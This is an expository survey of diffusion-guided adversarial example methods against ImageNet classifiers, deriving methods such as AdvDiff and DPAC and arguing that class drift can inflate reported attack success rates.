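# Guided diffusion sampling for natural-looking adversarial examples against image classifiers

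## Adversarial images and how diffusion models make pictures

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers often test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 object classes. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier labels wrongly although a person can easily tell what it shows. Early adversarial examples were photographs with tiny changes to their pixels. Since 2023, several research groups have made them with diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. They steer the generator while it makes or edits a picture, so that the result looks ordinary but the classifier still mislabels it. The classifier they are trying to fool is called the *victim classifier*.

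Suppose someone asks a generator for a burger but steers it towards "banana", and the victim classifier labels the result "banana". If the steering has turned the picture into a banana, the classifier is right, and counting the image as a successful attack mistakes the generator's error for the classifier's. How often this happens is one of two recurring questions in the subject. The other is whether an image that still plainly shows a burger exposes a fault that matters in ordinary use, as a failing test case exposes a bug in a program, or is a trick input that only an attacker would produce. An image is a *valid test failure* if the classifier gets it wrong and the image is recognisable, still shows the class it should show, and belongs to the inputs the classifier is meant to handle. This is a much stricter standard than an attack has to meet to succeed.

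### Three kinds of adversarial example

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), a recent diffusion attack, gives definitions that apply across the field. Let $f$ be the classifier, $\mathcal{I}_\mathcal{U}$ the set of all images it accepts, and $\mathcal{I}_\mathcal{N}$ the natural images among them. The true class of an image $x$ is $\mathcal{O}(x)$, where the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ is a "perfect" human who labels every image correctly.

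An *unrestricted adversarial example* is any image on which classifier and oracle disagree:

$$\mathcal{A}_\mathcal{U} = \{x \in \mathcal{I}_\mathcal{U} : f(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

A *norm-bounded* example must also lie close to some natural image. The altered image $x'$ is a natural image $x$ plus a change $\delta = x' - x$ whose size may not exceed a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{A}_\mathcal{C} = \{x' \in \mathcal{A}_\mathcal{U} : \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon \ \text{for some}\ x \in \mathcal{I}_\mathcal{N}\}$$

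The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure size. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any single colour value. A common limit is 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A *natural adversarial example* is a natural image that the classifier gets wrong as it stands:

$$\mathcal{A}_\mathcal{N} = \{x \in \mathcal{I}_\mathcal{N} : f(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

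Since $\delta$ may be zero, every natural example is also norm-bounded, and every norm-bounded example is also unrestricted. This nesting depends on the definitions used. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), the source of much of this vocabulary, also requires for a norm-bounded example that the classifier label the original image correctly and that the change preserve the image's true class. A photograph that is misclassified without any change therefore does not automatically qualify. Song and colleagues' oracle is defined only for images that look realistic to people, whereas the oracle of Collins and colleagues labels everything the classifier accepts, including television static. Song and colleagues would therefore not count an unrecognisable generated image as an adversarial example of any kind.

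Natural adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, and Collins and colleagues trace many of them to misleading context. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with open water may fail on a shark lying on sand. In their examples from ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that ImageNet classifiers misclassify, a standard classifier labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough and a snail as a cockroach. The term is now used more loosely. Several papers, including *NatADiff*, call their generated images natural adversarial examples, although no generated image meets the strict definition.

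Norm-bounded examples come out of an optimisation, and the standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a photograph $z_0$ with label $y$. At each round it computes how the classifier's loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from $y$, would respond to a change in each pixel. It shifts every pixel a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the image has now left the permitted neighbourhood of the original, a projection $P$ puts it back at the nearest permitted point:

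$$z_{i+1} = P_{z_0,\epsilon}\big(z_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{z_i} L(f(z_i), y))\big)$$

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies this update, written here with an explicit step size, to the half-finished picture inside a diffusion model. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients, which means full access to its internals or to those of a similar model.

### From the oracle to the intended label

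Nobody has an oracle for an image's true class, but none is needed when the bound is small enough, because the original's label still applies. A photograph of a burger with invisible changes still shows a burger. Without the bound, there is no nearby original to supply the label. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no restriction on the attacker, accepting that human judges would have to establish the true class of every submitted image.

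Song and colleagues looked for the label in the generator instead. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks in competition: a generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. In their variant the generator also takes a class label, so that $g(z, y)$ should be a picture of class $y$, and an auxiliary classifier $c$ learns to recognise the classes alongside. After training they left the generator alone and searched for a $z$ that minimises

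$$-\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\} \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

The first term falls as the victim classifier becomes more confident of the wrong label. The second penalizes any $z$ far from a random starting point $z^0$; without it, the search might end at the same picture every time. The third falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident of the requested class. This classifier is an automated but unreliable substitute for the oracle, because it helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Song and colleagues hypothesize that they do.

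Their reasoning about labels has one step that matters for everything since. If the generator were ideal, every picture it made on request for class $y$ would truly show $y$. One could then find all unrestricted adversarial examples by looking for inputs with $f(g(z,y)) \neq y$, with no human involved. Song and colleagues knew that their generator was not ideal and had crowd workers label the results. Later work often kept the shortcut as the definition. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, define the set of unrestricted examples as

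$$A_{\text{UAE}} = \{x \in \mathcal{G}(z_{\text{adv}}, y) \mid y \neq f(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the generator, $z_{\text{adv}}$ an input the attacker has adjusted, and $y$ the class the attacker requested. The oracle has gone. In its place stands the *intended label*, the class requested from the generator or, for an edited photograph, the class of the original. Dai and colleagues do write that people should still see the image as class $y$, but nothing in the formula enforces it.

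The same substitution happens inside the algorithms. Chen and colleagues describe unrestricted examples as images that humans categorise correctly, but their inner loop stops as soon as the predicted class differs from $y$. Collins and colleagues include the oracle in their definitions, but even they end the search for an image once the classifier returns the target label, whatever the picture then shows. The main metric usually reported, the *attack success rate*, is the share of images whose predicted class differs from the intended label. It matches the oracle's judgement only as long as the pictures still show their intended classes.

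| The finished image shows | The classifier returns | Counts as a success | Is the classifier wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the intended class | another class | yes | yes |
| the intended class | the intended class | no | no |
| another class | that same class | yes | no |
| another class | the intended class | no | yes |
| another class | some third class | yes | yes, but on a class nobody requested |
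| nothing recognisable | anything but the intended class | yes | there is no true class to compare with |

A generated image has undergone *class drift* when its true class is no longer the intended label. If $A$ is the attack success rate and $d$ is the share of all images that have drifted, then at least $A - d$ of the images both keep their class and fool the classifier. With a hypothetical success rate of 95% and drift of 10%, at least 85% of the images are true successes. With a success rate of 30% and the same drift, up to a third of the successes could be false. Drift can therefore distort results most when success rates are low, as they typically are when researchers make images with one classifier's gradients and test them on another (*transfer*). The classifier will also get some generated images wrong without any attack. Measuring how many requires an *unguided control*, a set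 of images made with the same generator and prompts but without the adversarial steering.

Drift was a known defect of the GAN attacks. Dai and colleagues attribute it to the generator training only on inputs $z$ from a standard normal distribution, while an attack moves $z$ to values that training never covered. GAN inputs also have few dimensions, so a small change to $z$ can alter the whole picture. The resulting image may be distorted or simply show the target class, and Dai and colleagues point out that the attack success rate doesn't measure either fault. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) still used a GAN but trained the generator against the victim classifier, and reported that this scaled to ImageNet. Diffusion attacks followed in 2023, including AdvDiff, DiffAttack and one that Chen and colleagues believed to be the first. Dai and colleagues expected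 diffusion to fix the drift because it spreads the change over many small steps, on data with many more dimensions than a GAN's input.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced the standard version.

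**Adding noise.** Take a training image $x_0$ and spoil it in $T$ steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, with a variance $\beta_t$ fixed in advance. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let $\beta_t$ rise from 0.0001 to 0.02. There is no need to go through the steps one at a time. With $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ the product of all $\alpha$ up to step $t$,

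$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noisy image is a weighted sum of the original and one draw of noise. On this schedule the two weights are equal at about step 260. By step 1,000 the original has a weight of roughly 0.006, so the image is practically all noise.

**Learning to denoise.** A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ takes the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Each training round, which uses no classifier, draws an image, a step and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$.

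**Estimating the clean image.** Anyone who has $x_t$ and a prediction of its noise can solve the mixing formula for the original:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The model thus produces an estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0$, at every step. Early estimates are poor because many images could lie under the same noise, and training with a squared-error loss pushes the model to predict their average. The estimates sharpen as the noise decreases. They are useful to attackers because the victim classifier has typically not been trained on noisy images. Collins and colleagues expect the classifier's gradients to be worse on the noisy image $x_t$, so they give it $\hat{x}_0$ instead.

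**Taking a step.** The sampler does not jump straight to $\hat{x}_0$. It moves to a slightly less noisy image, which it draws around a weighted average of the estimate and the current image:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\beta_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_0 + \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ is its strength, which is zero at the last step. Ho and colleagues instead write the step as subtracting a multiple of the predicted noise. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows that the two forms are equivalent. The sampler then makes a new estimate from $x_{t-1}$ and repeats the process. A nudge at one step therefore affects the final picture only through the later steps, where the network works on the altered image and may remove the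 nudge or build on it.

**Deterministic sampling.** Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM) use the same trained network with a different step. In the deterministic form the sampler adds no fresh noise. It takes the estimate of the clean image and mixes the predicted noise back in at the next lower level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

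This works with far fewer steps; Collins and colleagues use 200. It also makes the final picture depend only on the starting noise and the prompt. An experimenter can therefore run the same start with and without adversarial steering and compare the results, which separates the effect of the attack from random variation.

**Latent diffusion.** Working on full-size images takes a lot of computation, so Stable Diffusion uses an autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image to a smaller array $z$ (the latent), and its decoder network $V_{\text{dec}}$ turns the latent back into pixels. All the noising and denoising happens on latents. The classifier takes pixels as input, so the attack has to include the decoder. Collins and colleagues compute the clean estimate in latent space, decode it, and pass the picture to the classifier. They then trace the gradient back through the decoder to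 find out how to change $z_t$, so the attacker never adjusts pixels directly.

### Steering the sampler

Left alone, the model produces some plausible image. To get an image of class $y$, one changes the direction of each step. The predicted noise already contains a direction, since

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The left side, called the score, points in the direction that most quickly makes $x_t$ more probable as a noisy version of a real image. By Bayes' rule, $p(x_t \mid y)$ is proportional to $p(x_t)\,p(y \mid x_t)$, so conditioning on a class $y$ adds the gradient $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$ to the score.

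**Classifier guidance**, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced, takes the extra gradient from a separate classifier $p_\phi$:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid y) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$$

The first term pulls towards plausible images of any kind. The second pulls towards images that the classifier assigns to $y$, and the guidance scale $\omega$ sets the strength of this second pull. In Ho and colleagues' sampler, the second term shifts the mean of the next image by $\omega\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$. Dai and colleagues leave out $\sigma_t^2$ when they state the ordinary rule but include it in their adversarial step, so guidance scales from different formulas are not directly comparable. The classifier needs special training on noisy images.

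**Classifier-free guidance**, due to Ho and Salimans, dispenses with the separate classifier. The noise predictor itself accepts a label, and during training it sometimes receives an empty label $\varnothing$ instead, so that one network learns to denoise with and without a class. (The step number $t$ is left out below.) At sampling time one runs it both ways and combines the results:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

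The first term is the prediction for an image of no particular class. The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when the label is added, and $w$ scales that change. At $w = 0$ the label has no effect, at $w = 1$ the sampler uses the conditional prediction, and larger values exaggerate whatever sets class $y$ apart. In a text-to-image model, a prompt takes the place of $y$. The algorithm in *AdvDiff* weights the conditional prediction by $1+w$ and the unconditional one by $-w$, so its $w$ is one less than the $w$ in the formula above.

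Neither rule guarantees that the image shows the requested class. Collins and colleagues observe that the guided distribution $\bar{p}$ is not the one that would result from adding noise to real images of class $y$. Guidance forces the sampler into regions where $y$ is more likely, but the theory that predicts where the sampler ends up no longer applies. Image quality often improves in practice, but no theorem guarantees that a picture shows class $y$ because the attacker requested it, so the intended label remains an assumption for people to check.

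Classifier guidance has a known failure that an attacker can exploit. When the guiding classifier has not been trained on noisy images, the sampler tends to produce a coherent picture that does not show the requested class, but that the classifier confidently assigns to it. This is close to what an attacker wants, such as a picture of a burger that is classified as a banana. The *adversarial guidance* of Dai and colleagues therefore combines two kinds of guidance in one sampler. Classifier-free guidance keeps the picture consistent with the intended label $y$, and a further term, $s\,\nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x)$, uses the victim classifier $f$ to steer it towards a wrong label $y_a$. The scale $s$ has to be large enough to change the classifier's output, but Dai and colleagues found that extremely high values made the images unrealistic.

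## Guiding a new image from noise: AdvDiffuser, AdvDiff and their derivations

When an attack starts from pure noise, the image keeps its intended class only if the generator steers it towards that class more strongly than the victim classifier steers it towards another. AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff can both start from noise, and neither changes how the diffusion model is trained. AdvDiffuser runs a small conventional attack between denoising steps, while AdvDiff adds a gradient term to each step. Dai and colleagues derive this term from Bayes' rule and offer the derivation as a reason to expect realistic images that rarely change class.

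### AdvDiffuser: an attack between denoising steps

Chen and colleagues place projected gradient descent inside the sampling loop. The sampler starts from noise and a requested class $y$, and repeats these operations at every step $t$:

1. The diffusion model, conditioned on $y$, removes some noise and returns a slightly cleaner image $z_0$.
2. The victim classifier labels the image. If the label is no longer $y$, the attack stops for this step.
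3. Otherwise the attack takes one projected gradient step away from $y$, staying within a distance $\epsilon_t$ of $z_0$. The loop then returns to operation 2, up to a fixed number of times.
4. If the attacker supplied a source photograph, the sampler blends part of it back in.

Chen and colleagues used 400 denoising steps on ImageNet, with up to 25 attack iterations per step. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, they used 100 steps with one iteration per step.

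The distance limit follows the diffusion model's noise schedule, with $\epsilon_t = \lambda\beta_t$, where $\lambda$ is 0.4 on ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\beta_t$ is 200 times larger at the start of sampling than at the end. The attack can therefore make its largest changes while many denoising steps remain to turn them into plausible shapes, and only tiny changes near the end, when no later step would clean up a visible pattern. Even the early changes are small compared with the sampler's own noise, because the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change across the whole image, while the noise has a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ in every pixel.

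This keeps the picture looking natural, but it does not guarantee that its class stays the same. The limit at each step is measured from the newly denoised image, so hundreds of small changes can add up. There is no limit on the total difference between the finished picture and the one the same noise would have produced without the attack.

The stopping rule probably matters more for the class. Early in sampling the picture is mostly noise, and a classifier with 1,000 classes will rarely return $y$ for it, so the loop stops before making any change. Most of the attack therefore probably happens later, once the victim can recognise $y$, even though the limit is loosest at the start. The rule also ends each attack as soon as the label flips, which leaves the picture just across the victim's decision boundary. If the next denoising step undoes the flip, the attack resumes.

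With a source photograph, a mask $m$ protects the main object. Chen and colleagues compute it with Grad-CAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to produce a heat map of the regions that support a given class. They add the right amount of noise to the photograph and combine it with the attacked image $z_I$:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{source}}_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot z_I$$

Here $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. At the last step the photograph carries no noise, so the finished picture matches the original exactly wherever $m = 1$. Because the heat map comes from the victim classifier, the mask can protect the wrong region. If the classifier recognises sharks by the water around them, the mask preserves the water and allows the shark to change. When the attacker starts without a photograph, $m$ is zero everywhere and the picture's class depends only on the generator's conditioning.

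### AdvDiff: a guidance step from Bayes' rule

Dai and colleagues object to the PGD steps because they interfere with a carefully designed sampling process. They ask instead what the next image $x_{t-1}$ should look like, given the current image $x_t$ and the condition that the victim returns a chosen wrong label $y_a$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y_a) = \frac{p(y_a \mid x_{t-1})\; p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p(y_a \mid x_t)}$$

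The second factor in the numerator is the ordinary sampling step towards the intended label $y$, a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The denominator does not depend on $x_{t-1}$ and can be ignored. For the remaining factor, Dai and colleagues use the victim's output $p_f$ and approximate its logarithm by a straight line around $\mu$:

$$\log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}) \approx \text{constant} + (x_{t-1} - \mu)\cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_{\mu} \log p_f(y_a \mid \mu)$$

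Adding this to the logarithm of the normal distribution and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + (x_{t-1}-\mu)\cdot g \;=\; -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is again a normal distribution with the same variance, but its mean has moved by $\sigma_t^2 g$. The sampler can therefore take its ordinary step and then add the shift:

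$$x_{t-1}^{\text{adv}} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, g(x_{t-1})$$

Here $g(x)$ is the victim's gradient $\nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ at the image $x$. The final formula differs from the derivation in two ways. It evaluates the gradient at $x_{t-1}$ instead of $\mu$, on the grounds that the two are close. It also includes a guidance scale $s$, although Bayes' rule corresponds to $s = 1$. Dai and colleagues set $s$ to 0.5 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.7 for ImageNet. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites a proof that classifier guidance with a scale other than 1 does not in general correspond to any valid probability density.

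The first factor has a larger gap. Exact conditioning needs the probability that the victim returns $y_a$ for the *finished* image, averaged over all the finished images the sampler could still reach from $x_{t-1}$. AdvDiff instead uses the victim's output for the half-finished, noisy image. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the victim cannot classify such images and that guidance has little effect in the early steps. On ImageNet they apply it only in the last fifth of sampling. The picture's main contents are largely settled by then, since on the schedule of Ho and colleagues it already has a weight of about 0.81 against 0.58 for the noise. This late start may help preserve the class as much as anything in the derivation does.

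The formula also fails for deterministic sampling, where $\sigma_t = 0$ and the added term vanishes. For ImageNet, where Dai and colleagues used the deterministic DDIM sampler, they change the predicted noise instead:

$$\hat\epsilon_t = \tilde\epsilon_t - g(x_t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon_t$ is the noise predicted with classifier-free guidance towards $y$. The change follows from the relation between predicted noise and score. It adds the victim classifier's gradient to the DDIM step, multiplied by a coefficient that the noise schedule determines. Dai and colleagues replace this coefficient with a scale they choose.

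They also tried an untargeted version, which lowers the victim's probability for $y$ instead of raising it for $y_a$. It misled other classifiers more often but reduced image quality. It works directly against the generator, because one term moves the image towards class $y$ while the other moves it away from what the victim recognises as $y$.

### Changing the starting noise

AdvDiff's other device acts on the noise $x_T$ from which sampling begins. The sampler runs to the end and produces an image $x_0$. The algorithm computes the victim's gradient for that finished image, adds it to the starting noise, and runs the sampler again:

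$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\, g(x_0)$$

The scale $a$ was 1.0 on MNIST, with ten rounds, and 0.5 on ImageNet, with five. The algorithm stores the image whenever the victim classifier predicts $y_a$.

Using the finished image avoids the problem of classifying noise, but the derivation is much weaker than the one for the guidance step. Dai and colleagues again start from Bayes' rule and arrive at the ratio

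$$\frac{p(y_a \mid x_T, x_0)}{p(y_a \mid x_0)}$$

The victim's label depends only on the finished image, $x_0$. Once $x_0$ is known, $x_T$ adds no information about the label, so the ratio equals 1 and provides no correction to the noise. Dai and colleagues obtain a correction by replacing the numerator with the victim's output for $x_T$, which is pure noise. They then approximate the difference with a straight line between $x_T$ and $x_0$, although the two images have almost nothing in common.

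Computing the correct gradient for the starting noise $x_T$ would require backpropagating from the finished picture $x_0$ through every sampling step. AdvDiff skips this and adds the gradient at $x_0$ directly to $x_T$, so the update is better understood as a heuristic that may work in practice. It can also change what the picture shows more than any other part of AdvDiff, because the starting noise determines the whole composition. Dai and colleagues found that more rounds raised the success rate but disturbed the noise distribution and lowered image quality, so they recommend using few.

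An attack with five rounds has five chances to fool the classifier. A fair unguided control would therefore generate pictures from five starting noises for each requested image and count a success if any of them fools the classifier.

### Adversarial images as a product of two distributions

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with Probabilistic Perspective*, describe the conflict between the two pulls in one formula. For a source photograph $x_{\text{ori}}$ and a target label $y_a$, they draw adversarial images from

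$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}, y_a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_a)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ is proportional to $e^{-c f(x,\, y_a)}$, where $f$ here is a loss that is small when the victim returns $y_a$, and $c$ sets its influence. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for images that resemble the photograph. The product of the two is large only where both are large, so the samples should look like the photograph and still receive the wrong label.

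Older attacks are a special case. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a normal distribution centred on the photograph, the formula penalises squared pixel distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from the product is then equivalent to running noisy gradient descent on the classic objective, a weighted sum of distance and classification loss. Their contribution is to replace the normal distribution with one learned by a diffusion model, which they fine-tune on the single photograph so that it produces variations of the same scene. They then sample from noise with the victim classifier's factor included.

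The victim's factor applies to the finished image, which does not exist yet during sampling. Zhang and colleagues split it into $T$ equal parts, one for each denoising step, and evaluate each part on the current estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0$. Each step is then approximately normal, with its mean shifted by

$$-\frac{c}{T}\,\Sigma\,\nabla f(\hat{x}_0, y_a)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the ordinary step. The result closely resembles AdvDiff's guidance, except that the victim sees a denoised estimate. The price is a separate round of fine-tuning for every photograph.

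AdvDiff fits the same scheme. With cross-entropy as the loss, $e^{-cf}$ is $p_f(y_a \mid x)^c$, so AdvDiff aims to sample from $p(x \mid y)\,p_f(y_a \mid x)^s$, where $p(x \mid y)$ covers the generator's whole class $y$ instead of variations on one photograph. This constrains the image less, because a model fine-tuned on one burger should rarely produce anything but that burger, whereas a model of the class "burger" includes odd and ambiguous pictures near the edge of the class.

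Zhang and colleagues also note that if images with high $p_{\text{vic}}$ really look like the target class, the product of the two factors favours images that show traces of both classes. On MNIST they saw these traces as a faint "shadow" of the target digit. To reduce it, they chose a loss that falls to zero as soon as the target label has the highest score, so the victim classifier then stops influencing the image.

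Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *DiffAdvMAP*, also treat the diffusion model as a prior and the attack as a condition. They sample from a posterior distribution that combines the prior with an adversarial constraint, which makes the attack effective, and a reconstruction constraint, which adapts it to different settings. By Bayes' rule, and if the two constraints are independent given the image, such a posterior has the form

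$$p(x \mid \text{adversarial},\, \text{reconstruction}) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(\text{adversarial} \mid x)\; p(\text{reconstruction} \mid x)$$

The reconstruction factor can tie the picture to a given image, as $p_{\text{dis}}$ does. The adversarial factor has the same ambiguity as $p_{\text{vic}}$.

### DPAC: guidance that should leave the density unchanged

Strong guidance visibly damages pictures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, try to explain this damage and remove its cause. They describe sampling as a random process in continuous time and guidance as an extra push $u_t$ at each moment. Let $\mathcal{P}^u$ be the distribution of complete sampling paths with guidance and $\mathcal{P}^0$ the distribution without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, then equals the total energy of the push:

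$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{P}^u \,\|\, \mathcal{P}^0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\,dt$$

The divergence between the finished images cannot exceed this amount. Under further assumptions, the energy also limits the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Lower energy therefore puts a tighter limit on how much the set as a whole can degrade.

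Lee and colleagues then ask which part of the push does the damage. The score $s_t$ points in the direction in which the density of images rises fastest. A push along it, forwards or backwards, takes the picture to a region of different density, while a push at right angles to it initially keeps the density the same. DPAC therefore removes the component of the victim's gradient $w$ that lies along the score:

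$$u = w - \frac{\langle w, s_t\rangle}{\langle s_t, s_t\rangle}\, s_t$$

The sampler scales the result to a fixed length before adding it, so that an unusually large gradient cannot ruin the picture.

Requiring every push to preserve the density exactly would defeat the attack. A push $v$ leaves the density $p_t$ unchanged if $\nabla\cdot(p_t v) = 0$. If every push met this condition, the finished pictures would have the same distribution as without guidance, and the victim would misclassify the same share of them. The mathematics in *DPAC* leads to the same conclusion. The ideal attack direction there is the gradient of a function, and all such gradients are orthogonal, on average over the density, to every push that preserves it, so the optimal density-preserving push is zero.

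DPAC avoids this result because its practical rule does not fully preserve the density. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\cdot(p_t v) = p_t\,(\nabla\cdot v + s_t\cdot v)$$

and the projection eliminates only the second term. Lee and colleagues describe the rule as an approximation that can leave some change in density. They also note that their energy formula no longer strictly applies once the sampler adds pushes of fixed length between denoising steps. Their support for the method is thus mainly experimental. At the strongest setting, FID was 45 with the projection and 69 without it; at the weakest, the projection cut the success rate from 97% to 50%. The removed component had evidently been doing much of the attack's work. The projection also cut the measured energy by about two-thirds at all five strengths. But every energy figure grows with the square of the chosen strength, so this is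 in effect one measurement repeated five times.

None of these measurements would reveal class drift. Lee and colleagues requested the first 100 ImageNet classes and set each target to the next class number, so an attack on a tench (class 0) succeeds if the classifier labels it a goldfish (class 1). If every picture had really turned into its target, the set would show classes 1 to 100 instead of 0 to 99. Its overall statistics would hardly differ, so FID could remain low.

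### VENOM and ScoreAdv

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, apply AdvDiff's type of guidance to Stable Diffusion, so that a text prompt determines the content. They replace the current gradient $g_t$ with a running average,

$$v_t = \beta\, v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight of earlier gradients. Averaging smooths out sudden changes of direction. A switch turns guidance off once the victim returns the target label and on again if later denoising restores the original one. After two failed attempts, guidance stays on. If the attacker names no target, the method selects the class that the victim considers most likely after the correct one. Such a class will often be visually similar to the intended one, which makes the attack easier but also shortens the way to a real change of class.

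*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses the same guidance step and starting-noise update as AdvDiff and adds an optional reference image, much as AdvDiffuser does. Its mask comes from ScoreCAM, which does not use gradients. ScoreCAM covers the image with each of the classifier's activation maps in turn and weights each map by the resulting class score. For attacks on image recognition, *ScoreAdv* gives the victim model the estimated clean image, but its formula for classifiers still uses the noisy one.

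### What the derivations prove

If all the approximations held exactly, AdvDiff would draw images from $p(x \mid y)$, the generator's distribution for the intended label, with extra weight on those that the victim assigns to $y_a$. Dai and colleagues conclude that these images still belong to class $y$ but lie on the wrong side of the victim's decision boundary. That conclusion again assumes an ideal generator, whose distribution for "burger" contains only burgers.

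The victim assigns a high probability of "banana" both to real bananas and to burgers it mistakes for bananas, and the gradient of that probability does not distinguish between the two. The derivation would still hold if the victim were a perfect classifier. Strong enough guidance could still raise the attack success rate, but every successful image would be a real banana. The derivation therefore cannot show that the victim misclassified an image.

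Even exact sampling can concentrate the generator's errors. Suppose a generator returns a banana for 1% of burger requests, and the victim classifier labels all of those bananas correctly but also labels 1% of the real burgers "banana". About half of the pictures labelled "banana" then really show bananas, so an error that affects 1% of pictures without the attack affects about half of the attack's successes.

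In the formulas, only the generator's conditioning opposes this drift, through the label or prompt and the weight of classifier-free guidance. The other safeguards (starting late, stopping when the label flips, or copying pixels from a photograph) are practical choices that may well be effective, but the derivations do not show how effective they are.

### A worked example with two classes

A one-dimensional example, in which each image is a single number, shows how drift can grow with guidance. The intended class, A, follows a normal distribution with mean −2 and variance 1, and class B follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same variance. The true boundary between them is 0, but the victim classifier's boundary is −1, so it labels everything above −1 as B.

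Adding guidance towards B with a constant gradient $g$ multiplies the density of class A by $e^{gx}$. Completing the square, as in AdvDiff's derivation, shows that this moves the mean from −2 to $-2 + g$ and leaves the variance unchanged. The victim misclassifies samples between −1 and 0, which still belong to A, but correctly classifies samples above 0, which now belong to B.

| Guidance $g$ | Samples the victim labels B | Of these, beyond the true boundary | Real mistakes, as a share of all samples |
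|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 45% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 93% | 74% | 24% |

The attack keeps improving as $g$ grows if success is judged by the intended label alone. But the share of real mistakes peaks at $g = 1.5$ and then falls, as more samples pass all the way through the gap between the two boundaries. Exact conditioning on the victim's prediction would do much better, because it would keep only those samples of the original class A that lie above −1. Its success rate would be 100%, with 14% of samples beyond the true boundary. The extra drift in the table comes from moving the whole distribution instead of selecting from it.

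A more accurate victim classifier makes the problem worse. With its boundary at −0.2 and $g = 1.5$, the victim labels 38% of the samples as B, and 81% of those are beyond the true boundary.

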